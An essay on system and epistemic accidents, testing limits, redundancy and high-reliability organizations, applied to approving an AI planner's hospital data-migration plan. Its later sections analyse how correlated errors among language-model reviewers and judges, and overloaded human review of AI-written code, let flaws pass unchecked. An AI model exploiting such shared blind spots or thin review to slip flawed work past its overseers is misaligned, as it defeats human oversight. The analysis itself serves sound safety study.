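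The closest case to an AI planner in this literature is the Remote Agent, an expert system that planned operations for NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft without human intervention. Kuhn and colleagues report that tests covering every pair of input values found more than 80 percent of the bugs that affected whether the planner reached a correct plan, or any plan, but only about half of the bugs in its engine and interfaces. The study did not cover larger combinations, so it does not show the maximum number of input values that must combine to trigger a planner's bugs.

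Kuhn and colleagues suggested that the numbers may be low in general because programmers seldom write conditions involving many variables. Of 7,685 branching conditions in aircraft software, 74 percent contained a single variable and 98 percent contained three or fewer. If that is the reason, the limit may not carry over to a chemical plant, where heat and pressure connect parts without anybody having written a condition. A low limit isn't evidence against Perrow either, since he counted four failures at Three Mile Island. NIST's figures do weaken the claim that nobody can examine enough combinations, but they weaken it much less for a reviewer who has only the plan on paper than for people who can run the system, or a good copy of it, many times.

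### Two things people mean by "unforeseeable"

Perrow and his followers often call system accidents unforeseeable, which can mean two different things. Sometimes the harmful combination follows from known facts, but there is too much material for the particular reviewer to examine. In other cases, nobody could have derived the combination from what was known at the time, because a necessary fact was missing or a shared belief was false.

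The hospital's vanishing backups are unforeseeable only because there is too much to examine. The plan contains everything needed to predict the problem, and a reviewer who misses it could find it with more time, a better method or a computer. Collins, in *Charles Perrow's Normal Accidents*, summarizes a typical accident in Perrow's book as one where nobody dreamed that X and Y would be out of order together, start a fire and silence the fire alarm. In many such cases too, the danger could be found in advance, because a wiring diagram would show that it was possible.

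Lake Peigneur, where an oil rig drilled into a salt mine, is harder to classify. The drillers and the miners each knew where they were working, but that information was in different offices. A reviewer with both maps could have seen the danger.

Some accidents are impossible to predict from existing knowledge, including what Downer calls epistemic accidents, in which a well-founded engineering belief turns out to be false. More reading does not help with these, because the reviewer checks the plan against the same false belief the planner used.

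Combinatorial testing has a similar limit. One expert told the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's that testers must identify the variables and their possible values before the method is effective. The tests leave out any variable that nobody has listed.

The number of possible combinations shows only that there are too many to examine. Downer's stronger claim, that normal accidents are impossible to predict "in principle as well as in practice", depends instead on how closely the dangerous small faults resemble the harmless ones. He adds that the exact coincidence at Three Mile Island might not recur if the same plant ran unaltered for ten thousand years. He is probably right, but Michelson had predicted the part of that coincidence that misled the operators.

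Paying for more time, more reviewers or a faster reviewer, perhaps an AI system, can reduce the number of combinations that nobody has examined, but it cannot supply a fact that nobody knows. When an accident is called unforeseeable, it is therefore useful to ask what the reviewers would have had to know, and whether anyone knew it.

### When every part works

Perrow's first premise is that parts fail, but Dulac and colleagues noted that some accidents happen without a failure. In the hospital plan, the pause works, the cleanup deletes exactly the files it should, and the copying takes nine days, without delay. Afterwards, an investigator could test every step and find nothing wrong.

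Many reviewers check a plan by asking what happens if each step fails. That question will not expose this flaw, because the harm comes from the steps succeeding. To find it, a reviewer has to ask what each step assumes about the others while they are working normally. The cleanup assumes that a new backup arrives every night, and nobody wrote this down because until now it had always been true.

An interaction between working parts can also be far more likely than several parts failing at once. If three steps each fail independently once in a thousand runs, all three will fail together about once in a billion runs. Three working steps that clash will clash every time the plan runs under the same conditions, so for a plan that someone will run only once, the clash is far more dangerous than the triple failure. But a single realistic rehearsal, long enough to include the ninth day, would expose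 the clash, while a triple failure might not show up in a million rehearsals.

The Three Mile Island accident also came partly from an interaction between parts that worked as intended. A valve stuck, but the pressurizer gauge was correct and the operators followed their training.

Someone could still defend the premise about failing parts by counting more things as parts. An essay on an aviation accident, *Perrow's `System Accidents'*, suggests that the interface between two parts can be considered a part too. On that view, the part that failed in the hospital plan was the arrangement between the pause and the cleanup. The redefinition is reasonable and may help, because it gives a reviewer a reason to put somebody in charge of each interface. But if any two steps can affect each other, a 40-step plan has 780 interfaces, and the reviewer has to check those as well as the steps.

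## Can testing find what review misses?

A rehearsal exposes a clash between two steps that each work alone only if it includes the conditions that cause the clash. Its designers must choose those conditions in advance, and they usually share the plan author's understanding of the system. Downer's main example is an airliner whose fuselage design passed every test that its maker and the regulator set before one of the aircraft lost part of its roof in flight.

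### Aloha Airlines Flight 243

On April 28, 1988, a Boeing 737 on a short flight from Hilo to Honolulu had just leveled off at 24,000 feet when about 18 feet of its upper fuselage tore away. The rush of air swept a flight attendant overboard to her death, and eight of the other 94 people on board were seriously injured. The pilots landed the plane on Maui.

The designers planned for tears in the fuselage skin. According to Downer, they divided it into ten-inch squares bordered by tear straps, strips of metal that stop or redirect a crack. If one square failed, the skin would flap open and release the pressure while the rest of the fuselage held. The design allowed for a tear of up to 40 inches, because the engineers thought the worst damage would come from a broken engine blade ripping through the cabin.

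Boeing tested these beliefs. Engineers cut into a pressurized section with two 15-inch blades, and the skin flapped open safely, leaving a hole of less than 40 inches. To test for fatigue, the weakening of metal under repeated loads, they pressurized and depressurized half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the number of flights in the design goal, and found no major cracks. The Aloha aircraft's fuselage failed after 89,680 flights, about 20 percent beyond the design goal but only 60 percent of what the test section survived.

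The difference lay in the joints where one sheet of skin overlapped the next. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Aloha Airlines Flight 243, N73711*, glue was meant to carry the load across these joints, but the gluing process was unreliable and left some areas with weak bonds or none. Moisture got in and corroded the metal, which pushed the sheets further apart. The rivets then carried the load, and small cracks formed at many neighboring rivet holes. Such cracks are hard to detect individually, and they can suddenly join into one long crack. This happened on Flight 243, and the straps could not contain the long crack.

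The false assumption was that a tear would begin as a single break in sound skin, which is the kind of break the blade test made. The fatigue test depended on a related assumption, that the number of pressurizations determined how fast a fuselage aged. The test section was therefore new, well glued and in a dry laboratory, while the Aloha aircraft was 19 years old, badly glued and flying in salt air. Boeing later tested an old airframe, but it was also well glued and had not flown in Hawaii. Another 150,000 cycles on either would probably have produced the same reassuring result.

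The belief in the straps also affected inspections. Several tests and the fleet's record had seemed to confirm it, so engineers classed a torn skin as damage that anybody would notice. They therefore left the thin fuselage skin out of a special inspection program for older aircraft, although inspecting it might have shown them they were wrong.

### Epistemic accidents and normal accidents

Downer calls this an epistemic accident because the engineers had good reasons for their false assumption. In Perrow's scheme it would be a component failure accident, since one structure failed from a known cause. Perrow thought people could prevent such accidents, but Downer argues that rigorous testing and inspection cannot prevent all of them, because engineers cannot tell a well-supported false belief from a true one until something breaks.

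| | Normal accident | Epistemic accident |
|---|---|---|
| Why nobody foresees it | Ordinary faults can combine in too many ways | A reasonable belief about the technology is false |
| Where it is more likely | Complex, tightly coupled systems | Highly innovative systems |
| Will it happen again? | Hardly ever in the same form | Probably, until somebody corrects the belief |
| What engineers learn | Little that is new about the parts | That their theory needs changing |

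A normal accident is unlikely to recur because it needs a rare coincidence, but a false belief behind a design affects every aircraft built to it, so the same failure can happen again. Three de Havilland Comets, early jet airliners, broke up in flight between May 1953 and April 1954. Downer attributes the 1954 losses to square windows, which concentrated stress at their corners. He argues that if Flight 243 had vanished over the ocean, other 737s would surely have failed in the same way.

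Because the wreck survived, engineers could learn from it. The accident is widely described as the defining event for aging-aircraft programs (Flight Safety Foundation, 2011). Regulators made corrosion control compulsory and began to require full-scale fatigue tests as evidence that such widespread cracking would not occur within an aircraft's intended service life. Downer wrote in 2010 that there had never been another incident like it.

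The link with innovation has less support. Downer argues that engineers using aluminum panels can draw on decades of research and service, while a panel made of a new composite is risky simply because the material is new. Perrow took nearly the opposite view, counting exotic new materials among the things that make modern aircraft safer. Downer admits that innovativeness is hard to measure, and Flight 243 does not illustrate his argument well, since aluminum was already well established.

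Normal and epistemic accidents also overlap more than the table suggests. Downer treats Three Mile Island as a normal accident that taught engineers nothing new about valves or warning lights. But its central interaction, which had already happened at Davis-Besse, contradicted what operators believed about the pressurizer level, and the industry changed its instructions after Three Mile Island. By Downer's criteria, that part of the accident looks epistemic, although a few engineers already knew the belief was false.

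### Whether someone should have known

The National Transportation Safety Board gave the probable cause of the Aloha accident as the airline's failure to detect the damage. The FAA account contains plenty of evidence for that finding. Airlines reported corrosion in these joints in 1970, and Boeing dropped the design two years later. By 1987 cracks had appeared in service, and Boeing issued an alert covering all the joints. The FAA ordered inspections only of the pair it thought most likely to crack. The joint that failed on Flight 243 was the left-hand counterpart of one that had already cracked on other aircraft.

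The airline's maintenance was also poor. Its flights were so short that its aircraft were pressurized about twice as often as Boeing's maintenance schedule assumed. It had split its major check into 52 pieces, and crews did some of them overnight. After the accident, inspectors found bulging skin, popped rivets or flaking paint along the joints of almost every 737 in the fleet. A passenger had noticed a crack while boarding and said nothing.

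Downer replies that American accident reports conventionally assign blame, and that maintenance looks messy wherever somebody examines it closely. He also finds it telling that the airline faced few sanctions, if any. These are reasonable cautions about the report, but he goes too far in claiming that the accident was neither preventable nor foreseeable. Competent inspection could have found the cracks, and repairing them would have prevented the accident. But nobody knew how much damage a missed crack could do. Everybody expected it to open a flap of skin and force an emergency landing, so corrosion that mechanics saw every day did not look like a threat to the whole roof.

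### Plans without precedent

Engineers can apply the lessons of an epistemic accident in aviation to the many similar aircraft still flying. A plan that someone runs only once can't be corrected this way. If the hospital's migration plan rests on a false belief, the first evidence may be the loss of the records, and the lesson will help only other hospitals. But if those hospitals use the same AI planner, it may build the same belief into all their plans. A failure at one hospital would then be a good reason to stop the other migrations immediately. There would be much less reason to stop them if the failure came from a freak coincidence.

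A good record on earlier plans is limited evidence about a new one. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered how far to trust a product because the method that produced it had always worked. If an observer starts with no opinion about the method and sees n successes in n attempts, the estimated chance that the next attempt succeeds is

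(n + 1) / (n + 2)

An AI planner whose last eight plans all worked would thus have a nine in ten chance of success with the ninth. Even that is probably too high, because the formula assumes that the new case comes from the same population as the earlier ones. The researchers doubted that this holds for most software and knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two products are. The assumption is false almost by definition for a plan without precedent.

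### What a run of clean tests proves

Testers can try to make up for the missing history by running the plan many times before the real run. Suppose that it fails in a fraction p of runs, and that the runs are independent. The chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. If that chance is below 5 percent for some value of p, then n clean runs count as evidence against that value, at what statisticians call the 95 percent confidence level. The highest failure rate that the clean runs do not rule out is the solution of

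(1 − p)^n = 0.05

which is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The table also shows how long the tests would take for the hospital plan, at nine days a run, one after another.

| Clean runs | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Time at nine days a run |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 9 months |
| 300 | 1% | 7 years |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 74 years |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 740 years |

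A test of 300 runs without a failure shows only that the failure rate is probably below 1 percent, though it may be far lower. If a harmful interaction needs an outside condition that occurs on average once in a thousand runs, there is about a 74 percent chance that the condition never occurs in 300 runs.

The runs also have to be independent. Three hundred simulations with the same inputs and timing amount to one test. Editing the plan after a failure restarts the count, at least in part. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault of any severity, and that running the repaired version for a long time without trouble seems to be the only way to gain confidence in it.

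### The results of 1993

Some industries need failure rates far below 1 percent. A common requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. Two 1993 papers showed that no feasible amount of testing could confirm such a rate for software.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated the expected wait for one failure in testing if a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. With one copy on test, the wait is more than 1.1 million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, it is 114 years, and budgets for such systems rarely allow more than ten copies.

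Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. They showed that, for an observer with no prior opinion, a program that has run for some time without failing has only an even chance of running that long again without failing. After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is one half, and the chance of another 9,000 is one tenth. An observer who starts with strong confidence can end with strong confidence, but nearly all of it then comes from the starting belief rather than the test. Relying on that belief is a problem in cases like Flight 243, where the starting belief was at fault.

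Fixing faults as they appear does not solve this problem. In data on a military-style command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure rose from about 289 units of running time after the 40th failure to 1,054 after the 130th. This improvement of less than four times took almost twelve times as much total running time. The faults that remain are those that rarely cause errors. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once per 5,000 years of running.

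Butler and Finelli's example of coincident errors bears most directly on interaction failures. Some systems run three separately written versions of a program and use the majority output, so two versions must fail together to do harm. Suppose that each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, the system would fail about three times in ten billion hours. If two versions instead fail together once in ten million hours, testers could run the system for 100 years and most likely never see it happen. They might well conclude that the failures were independent, and so overrate the system's reliability by a factor of about 300.

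Most plans do not need to meet aircraft standards. A hospital, for example, might accept one chance in 10,000 of losing its records. By the 1993 results, 30,000 realistic runs without a failure would then be enough. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complained that even sympathetic readers had taken a fixed numerical limit from their work. The limit depends on the system and the evidence available about it.

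Butler and Finelli also found an exception for systems that receive inputs infrequently. If a system received one input a month and testers could check each input in a tenth of a second, testing it to the aircraft standard would take about 16 days. They thought the exception was of little use for flight controls, which handle ten inputs a second or more. But many plans also receive inputs infrequently, and a computer can simulate a nine-day migration in much less than nine days.

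### Rehearsing an AI planner's plan

Fast simulation makes it possible to run enough tests. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini accepted that faster computers had made very long tests feasible, but said the doubt was now whether testers could trust the simulated environment and the procedure that decides whether each run succeeded.

Suppose the hospital's engineers build a staging environment, a rehearsal copy of the real system, and load it with a tenth of the records. Copying then takes less than a day, so the pause and the cleanup never clash, because the plan finishes long before the last backup is seven days old. If the engineers ran the rehearsal 300 times without a failure, the results would put the failure rate below 1 percent in the staging environment, while the plan would still fail every time at the hospital. Like Boeing's engineers, they would have left out something they believed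 did not matter, and it is reasonable to believe that having fewer records only shortens the job.

More runs cannot correct this kind of error. Whoever approves the plan could more usefully ask how the rehearsal differs from the real run, and what they would have to believe to ignore each difference. For the hospital, the differences might include the amount of data, the length of the run, the age of the equipment and the other jobs running at the same time. The list will not be complete, but the amount of data is an obvious entry, and asking why it doesn't matter might lead someone to notice the nine days.

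An AI planner may write a somewhat different plan each time someone asks. If engineers rehearse 300 different plans once each without a failure, the results are evidence about the planner, and they support the plan awaiting approval only so far as it resembles the others. A reviewer who wants evidence about one plan has to insist that the engineers rehearse that exact plan and that the hospital then run it without changes.

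Rehearsals can predict real performance when testers choose the conditions carefully. Littlewood and Strigini mention industrial projects in which the test cases statistically matched real use and later operation confirmed the predictions. But they also wrote in 1993 that nobody could use the standard models to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another, because nobody knew how to measure how demanding an environment was. People designing a simulation of a system that has run for years can draw on records of its real use, but for a plan that does something new, they have to guess the conditions.

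### What tests and real use do well

Testing is still worthwhile because testers find the most frequent faults first. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, a program failed on 98 percent of inputs at the first stage of debugging, 0.26 percent at the third and 0.08 percent at the sixth. For a plan that will run once, those frequent faults are most of what matters. Combinatorial testing extends this benefit to interactions between conditions that somebody has thought to list.

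Real use can reveal problems that nobody listed. Boeing's laboratory never produced a corroded joint, but reports of them had come in from the fleet by 1970, eighteen years before the accident. That evidence was available only because airlines flew the aircraft in rain and salt air, with the glue as the factory had actually applied it. Real use can also mislead. The fleet's record had seemed to confirm that the tear straps would hold, but apparently no 737 in service had tested them under the conditions that mattered until Flight 243.

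The hospital could get some evidence of this kind by moving one department at a time and keeping the old servers running. Each move would involve the real network, staff and cleanup job. But one department's records might copy in a few hours, so the first moves would miss the clash for the same reason the staging environment did. To catch it, the hospital would have to leave the backups paused for as long as the full migration would take, while keeping a separate copy of that department's records. Staged use finds only the interactions that can occur at each stage's scale and duration.

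It also yields few trials. Ten departments moved without trouble would still be consistent with a failure rate as high as about 26 percent, whereas a simulator can run thousands of trials overnight. A careful approver would want both, because the simulator can test many variations of the known conditions and the real moves can show whether those were the right conditions to vary. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining a good record for the method with a long failure-free test of the product justifies more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

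## Do extra reviewers and safeguards make an accident less likely?

Careful reading and rehearsal both miss some interaction failures, so people usually add safeguards, such as an alarm, a backup step or a second person to check the first. Perrow doubted that this would help much in a complex, tightly coupled system. A safeguard is another part that can fail and affect other parts, so adding one also creates new ways for parts to interact. As Dulac and colleagues summarize the argument, every effort to make such a system safer adds complexity and so makes accidents more likely.

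Adding one step to a 40-step plan creates 40 new pairs of steps and 780 new triples. Most of these combinations are harmless, but the people who approved the original plan never considered any of them. Suppose the hospital would have needed only six days to copy its records, but a cautious reviewer asks for a check of each batch before the next one starts. The checks work perfectly, but they stretch the job to nine days, and on the eighth day the cleanup deletes the last backup.

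Whether a safeguard helps on balance depends on three quantities. Let a be the chance that the danger arises, e the share of those cases that the safeguard stops, and b the chance that the safeguard causes an accident of its own. It reduces the number of accidents only if

a × e > b

If a danger arises once in 10,000 runs and a safeguard stops nine cases in ten, the safeguard prevents nine accidents in every 100,000 runs, so it must cause fewer than nine to reduce the total. If the accidents it causes would be much more or less harmful than those it prevents, each number also has to be multiplied by the harm. A safeguard against a rare danger therefore has to be very dependable, because it can cause an accident on any run but can prevent one only on the few runs where the danger arises. Perrow's argument gives a reason to expect safeguards to cause more accidents than designers think, but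 no reason why they must always cause more than they prevent.

### The Fermi reactor

In October 1966 part of the core melted at Fermi Unit 1, a Michigan reactor cooled by liquid sodium. Lochbaum (2016), in *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, traces the accident to a safety feature the designers added late. Somebody had worried that in a meltdown the metal panels under the core would funnel the molten fuel into one place, where the chain reaction could restart. The designers installed six sloping metal guides to spread the fuel out and covered them with thin liners of zirconium, which has a high melting point.

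Two of the liners, which were held in place by screws, came loose. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Meltdown Proof*, investigators later theorized that the pressure of the flowing sodium had torn them free. The sodium carried the liners upward, where they kept coolant from flowing properly through some of the fuel, and two fuel elements partly melted.

The reactor's temperature sensors had shown signs of trouble for months. In June the sodium leaving one fuel element was 20 to 25 percent hotter than the rest, and in August the difference was 40 to 47 percent. Workers suspected the sensors were faulty and moved four fuel elements to check. They restarted the reactor on October 4. The next afternoon the temperatures were high again, but the operators shut the reactor down only after radiation alarms went off. Workers at another sodium-cooled reactor, in California, had also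 blamed their instruments during a similar accident seven years earlier.

The accident shows that a device meant to limit the damage from a meltdown can cause one. It is weaker evidence for Perrow's larger claim that nobody can foresee such interactions. Lochbaum argues that the designers could have avoided the accident by asking an ordinary question about a single part: what would happen if a liner broke loose? Workers removed the guides after deciding that they served no useful safety function, so the designers had accepted a new hazard for little or no protection. Dulac and colleagues write that the accident permanently disabled the reactor, but it restarted years later.

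### Why duplicates can backfire

Fermi's liners were an addition, not a duplicate. The political scientist Scott Sagan, who also studied accidents and near misses involving US nuclear weapons, looked at what happens when an organization simply adds more of the same protection. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at nuclear facilities. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that more guards might produce less security, for three reasons:

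- **Common-mode error.** A single cause can defeat several safeguards at once. An extra guard may even add such a cause, because each new guard is another person who might secretly be working for the attackers.
- **Social shirking.** People watch less carefully when they know that somebody else is watching too.
- **Overcompensation.** People who feel better protected take more risks, as a plant manager might who runs the machinery faster after installing a second alarm.

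Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system with a growing number of guards, and the results supported two of the paper's three hypotheses. A simulation can show that a mechanism would produce the effect under the modeler's assumptions, but not how often real guards behave that way.

Hospitals have better data because in many of them nurses check each other's work before giving a drug. *Improving Patient Safety in Hospitals* (Tamuz and Harrison, 2006) applies normal accident theory and high-reliability theory to this practice. Normal accident theory highlights how a second checker can dilute each nurse's responsibility for finding a mistake, and high-reliability theory highlights how routine checking can dull awareness of risk.

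The measured benefit of a second check is small. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic comparison in which 2.98 errors per 1,000 medications got past a single check and 2.12 got past a double check. A second nurse who caught 90 percent of the errors the first missed would have left about 0.3 per 1,000. The second check seems to have removed only 29 percent, although some errors may have happened after the check, too late for either nurse to catch.

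*Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* reports a similar effect, a 30 percent lower risk of omitted doses. It also cites a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that double-checking lowers error rates, partly because most studies never established whether the two nurses had checked independently. They may often not have done so. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a 2026 review, lists several suspected reasons, including that nurses treat the check as an automatic routine, that they rely on each other, and that junior nurses are reluctant to question a senior's work. The poor results may therefore reflect how hospitals carry out the second check more than what an independent check could achieve.

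### What a second reviewer is worth

Reading a plan adds no steps to it, so Perrow's point about complexity applies to reviewers only when their requests change the plan, as happened with the batch checks, but Sagan's point about common causes applies to every reviewer.

Suppose that two reviewers each miss 10 percent of the flaws in a plan. If their errors are independent, both miss a given flaw with probability 0.1 × 0.1, so 1 percent of the flaws get past them. If they miss exactly the same flaws, 10 percent get past them and the second reviewer has added nothing. In general, the share that gets past both is

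m × q

where m is the share that the first reviewer misses and q is the share of those that the second also misses. The independent reviewers have a q of 0.1 and the identical ones a q of 1. For the nurses, q was about 0.7, if the same number of errors occurred under both arrangements.

Real reviewers probably fall between the extremes. Suppose half of the flaws each reviewer misses are hidden from all of them, perhaps because the plan leaves out a necessary fact, and the reviewers miss the other half independently. Then 5 percent of the flaws are hidden from everyone, and each reviewer misses one in 19 of the rest.

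| Reviewers | Flaws missed by all, independent errors | Flaws missed by all, half of the errors shared | Flaws missed by all, identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.0% | 10% |

When reviewers share blind spots, a second reviewer nearly halves the number of missed flaws, but the third and later ones reduce it almost no further. Another reader of the same document helps least when the problem lies outside the document, as the salt mine did at Lake Peigneur.

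Reviewers can also miss interactions when they divide the work. If two people each take half of a 40-step plan, each can examine the 190 pairs of steps within their own half. Neither examines the 400 pairs that have one step in each half, though both can truthfully report that they checked everything they were given.

### When the reviewers are language models

An organization that uses an AI planner will probably want AI reviewers too, since they are cheap and fast. Many such systems are language models, which often learn from much the same text. Having one company's model review another's plans helps only to the extent that the two make different mistakes.

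Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of 14,042 exam questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, versus the 33 percent expected if they chose randomly among the three wrong options. On another set, in which most questions had ten options, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent.

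Changing companies made little difference. Two models from the same company agreed on their errors only about 2 percentage points more often than comparable models from different companies in the first set, and about 7 points more often in the second. Accuracy mattered more in the first set, and in both, more accurate models had more similar errors even when their makers and designs differed. Kim and colleagues note that a separate 2025 study by Goel and others also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. If that trend continues, better models will be better reviewers, but they will be more likely to miss the same problems.

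Some of the agreement may come from bad exam questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models and found 160 questions that all of them got wrong. In at least some cases where nearly all the models chose the same "wrong" answer, the test was flawed.

These percentages describe which wrong answer two models choose when both are wrong. A reviewer who overlooks a flaw can give only one wrong answer, that the plan is fine, so it matters more how often models fail on the same items. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) has some evidence on this. At least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions, so all 15 failed on 1.6 percent. If each model had been right only half the time and their errors had been independent, all 15 would have failed on only about one question in 33,000.

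A majority vote of the 15 models was correct 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. When models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time, so the most popular answer was often wrong. With four options per question, 15 models guessing at random would include a correct answer about 98.7 percent of the time, so the 98.4 percent doesn't mean that some model nearly always knew the answer.

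Another reason not to combine reviews of a plan by voting is that an approver can check a specific objection, whereas an exam taker who sees 14 answers of B and one of C can't tell from the answers alone which is right. If 14 reviewers say the hospital plan is safe and one says the cleanup will delete the last backup on the eighth day, the approver can count the days. One specific objection that somebody can check should therefore outweigh any number of approvals. The drawback is that somebody also has to check the mistaken objections, and 15 reviewers could produce a lot of them.

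Kim and colleagues also had models grade one another. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company or family, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. An AI reviewer can go wrong in the same way. If the planner wrongly assumed that the copying would take two days and the reviewer makes the same estimate, the reviewer won't object.

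A planner that checks its own work makes the problem worse. It has already removed the flaws it can recognize, so the ones left in the finished plan are those it tends to overlook. A reviewer that tends to overlook the same kinds of flaws will catch a smaller share of these than of the flaws in a general test. A fair test would give the reviewer plans with flaws the planner had missed and count how many it found.

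Being different is not enough reason to choose a weaker reviewer over a stronger one. Two reviewers together cannot miss more than the better one misses alone, so a second reviewer that misses 4 percent of flaws leaves at most 4 percent undetected, even if the first reviewer misses all of the same ones. A second reviewer that misses 10 percent, half of which the first also misses, leaves 5 percent. Answering exam questions and rating résumés, which Kim and colleagues also studied, are very different from finding a clash between two steps of a plan, so the overlap between AI reviewers of plans could be larger or smaller than these studies suggest.

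### Reviewing more than anyone can read

Whoever settles the reviewers' objections has limited time, and AI systems can produce plans much faster than people can read them. Software companies already face this problem with code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before the developer merges it into the product.

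By April 2026, pull requests per active developer had risen from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, and the company labeled about 90 percent of them as AI-authored. Total pull requests had grown 3.1 times but reviewers only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests that an automated reviewer examined | about 19% | about 84% |
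| Pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month while approving twice as many without comment. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed amount of careful attention, and the extra changes went through without it. Because the total number of changes had tripled, the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

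Despite this, the usual measures of quality hardly moved. The share of proposed changes that developers merged fell only slightly, from 91 to 85 percent. Reverts, which are changes that undo an earlier change, also fell slightly as a share of the total. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But the results would look the same if the automated reviewers caught about as many faults as people had, or if people had never caught many of the faults that lead to reverts, and the data can't show which explanation is right.

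The merge rate is weak evidence, because the company had changed the review that decides what gets merged. The revert rate is more informative, but it counts only harm that somebody noticed, traced to a particular change and repaired by undoing it. It is a poor measure of interaction failures, because when two changes are each harmless alone, neither is obviously the one to undo, and a developer may write a new fix instead. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests, but He and colleagues could not tell whether the fixes repaired new AI-written code or older faults.

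Reverts also happen only after a problem appears, and the study ended while the company was still merging changes at its highest rate. He and colleagues add that their measures do not cover defects, incidents or how hard the code will be to maintain, and that the rapid growth in pull requests lowers the share of reverts.

This was one company, with generous budgets and many new projects, in a field where some thin reviews are tolerable because people can undo most mistakes. The hospital cannot undo a deletion once the last copy of its records is gone, so a low revert rate at a software company is poor evidence that thin review would be safe at the hospital.

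### The engineers' reply

Dulac and colleagues find Perrow's basic argument about redundancy very compelling, and they rank redundancy well below removing hazards, simplifying designs and decoupling parts. One of their examples is color-coding wires and shaping connectors to fit only the right socket. Changing a connector's shape makes one mistake impossible without adding a part, whereas an alarm that detects bad wiring is an extra part that can fail.

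The hospital can do something similar by changing the cleanup so that it never deletes the newest backup, however old it is. This adds no step to the plan. It also works whether the copying runs long because of the batch checks, a slow network or something nobody thought of, so it does not depend on a reviewer noticing the clash.

In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, the journal version of the engineers' paper, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) also criticize both schools for confusing reliability with safety. A spare part makes a system more reliable because it takes over when the original fails, but it doesn't necessarily make the system safer. In the hospital plan nothing fails, so a second cleanup job, ready to run if the first one failed, would only make the deletion more certain.

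The reply has limits, because the engineers' own list of alternatives includes monitoring and interlocks (devices that block an action until conditions are safe), and both add parts. The repairs at Fermi were similarly mixed, as workers removed the remaining zirconium but also installed a new instrument to detect malfunctions.

Dulac and colleagues accept that people build complex, tightly coupled systems because these often do more and run more efficiently, but they say simpler systems can usually achieve the same basic goals. They add that how much risk to accept for the extra efficiency is a moral and political question that engineers can inform but not settle.

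Perrow partly agreed with them. In *Accidents, Normal* he wrote that almost all the systems that began as complex and tightly coupled had since become more linear or more loosely coupled, and that nuclear plants might do so in time. But he doubted that companies under pressure to produce would choose the safer design. He wrote that owners were running more of these systems "hotter, faster, bigger", and that the number of risky systems was still growing.

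## How do high-reliability organizations avoid accidents?

In the mid-1980s a few researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, noticed that some organizations running hazardous technology did much better than Perrow's theory suggested. Todd La Porte was a political scientist who had been an attack pilot in the Marine Corps and, like Perrow, had helped President Carter's commission study Three Mile Island. Gene Rochlin had trained in physics, and Karlene Roberts was an organizational psychologist. The organizational theorist Karl Weick soon joined them. Perrow worked largely from documents about accidents, but the Berkeley group watched people do dangerous work on ordinary days.

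### What the Berkeley group observed

According to Bourrier's *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project* (2011), the group first studied the US air traffic control system, the power network of the California utility Pacific Gas and Electric, and two nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, the Enterprise and the Carl Vinson. It later added Diablo Canyon, the same utility's nuclear plant. Roberts, in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, remembers the plant as one of the original three and does not list the power network. Either way, the researchers chose organizations they already believed met an unusually high standard, rather than drawing a large sample to find out which were reliable.

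Three senior researchers went to sea on the carriers for five to ten days at a time over three years. One might work on the flight deck while another watched the bridge and the third learned to launch and land aircraft from the tower. They typed up notes every few hours when the pace allowed. Formal interviews and questionnaires had proved of little use, because nobody knew enough about such places to write good questions.

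*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) is the group's main report on aircraft carriers. Air traffic control and the power network relied on careful selection, long training and stable teams, but carrier crews changed constantly. Half of a ship's officers left each year, and almost the whole crew changed every forty months or so. Many of the sailors were about twenty years old. The researchers nevertheless credited the turnover with making the ships safer, because everyone was always teaching or learning, newcomers questioned old habits, and people who moved between ships took lessons with them. Chief petty officers, the senior enlisted specialists, supplied the long memory. The group could not test this explanation directly because it had no carrier with a stable crew for comparison.

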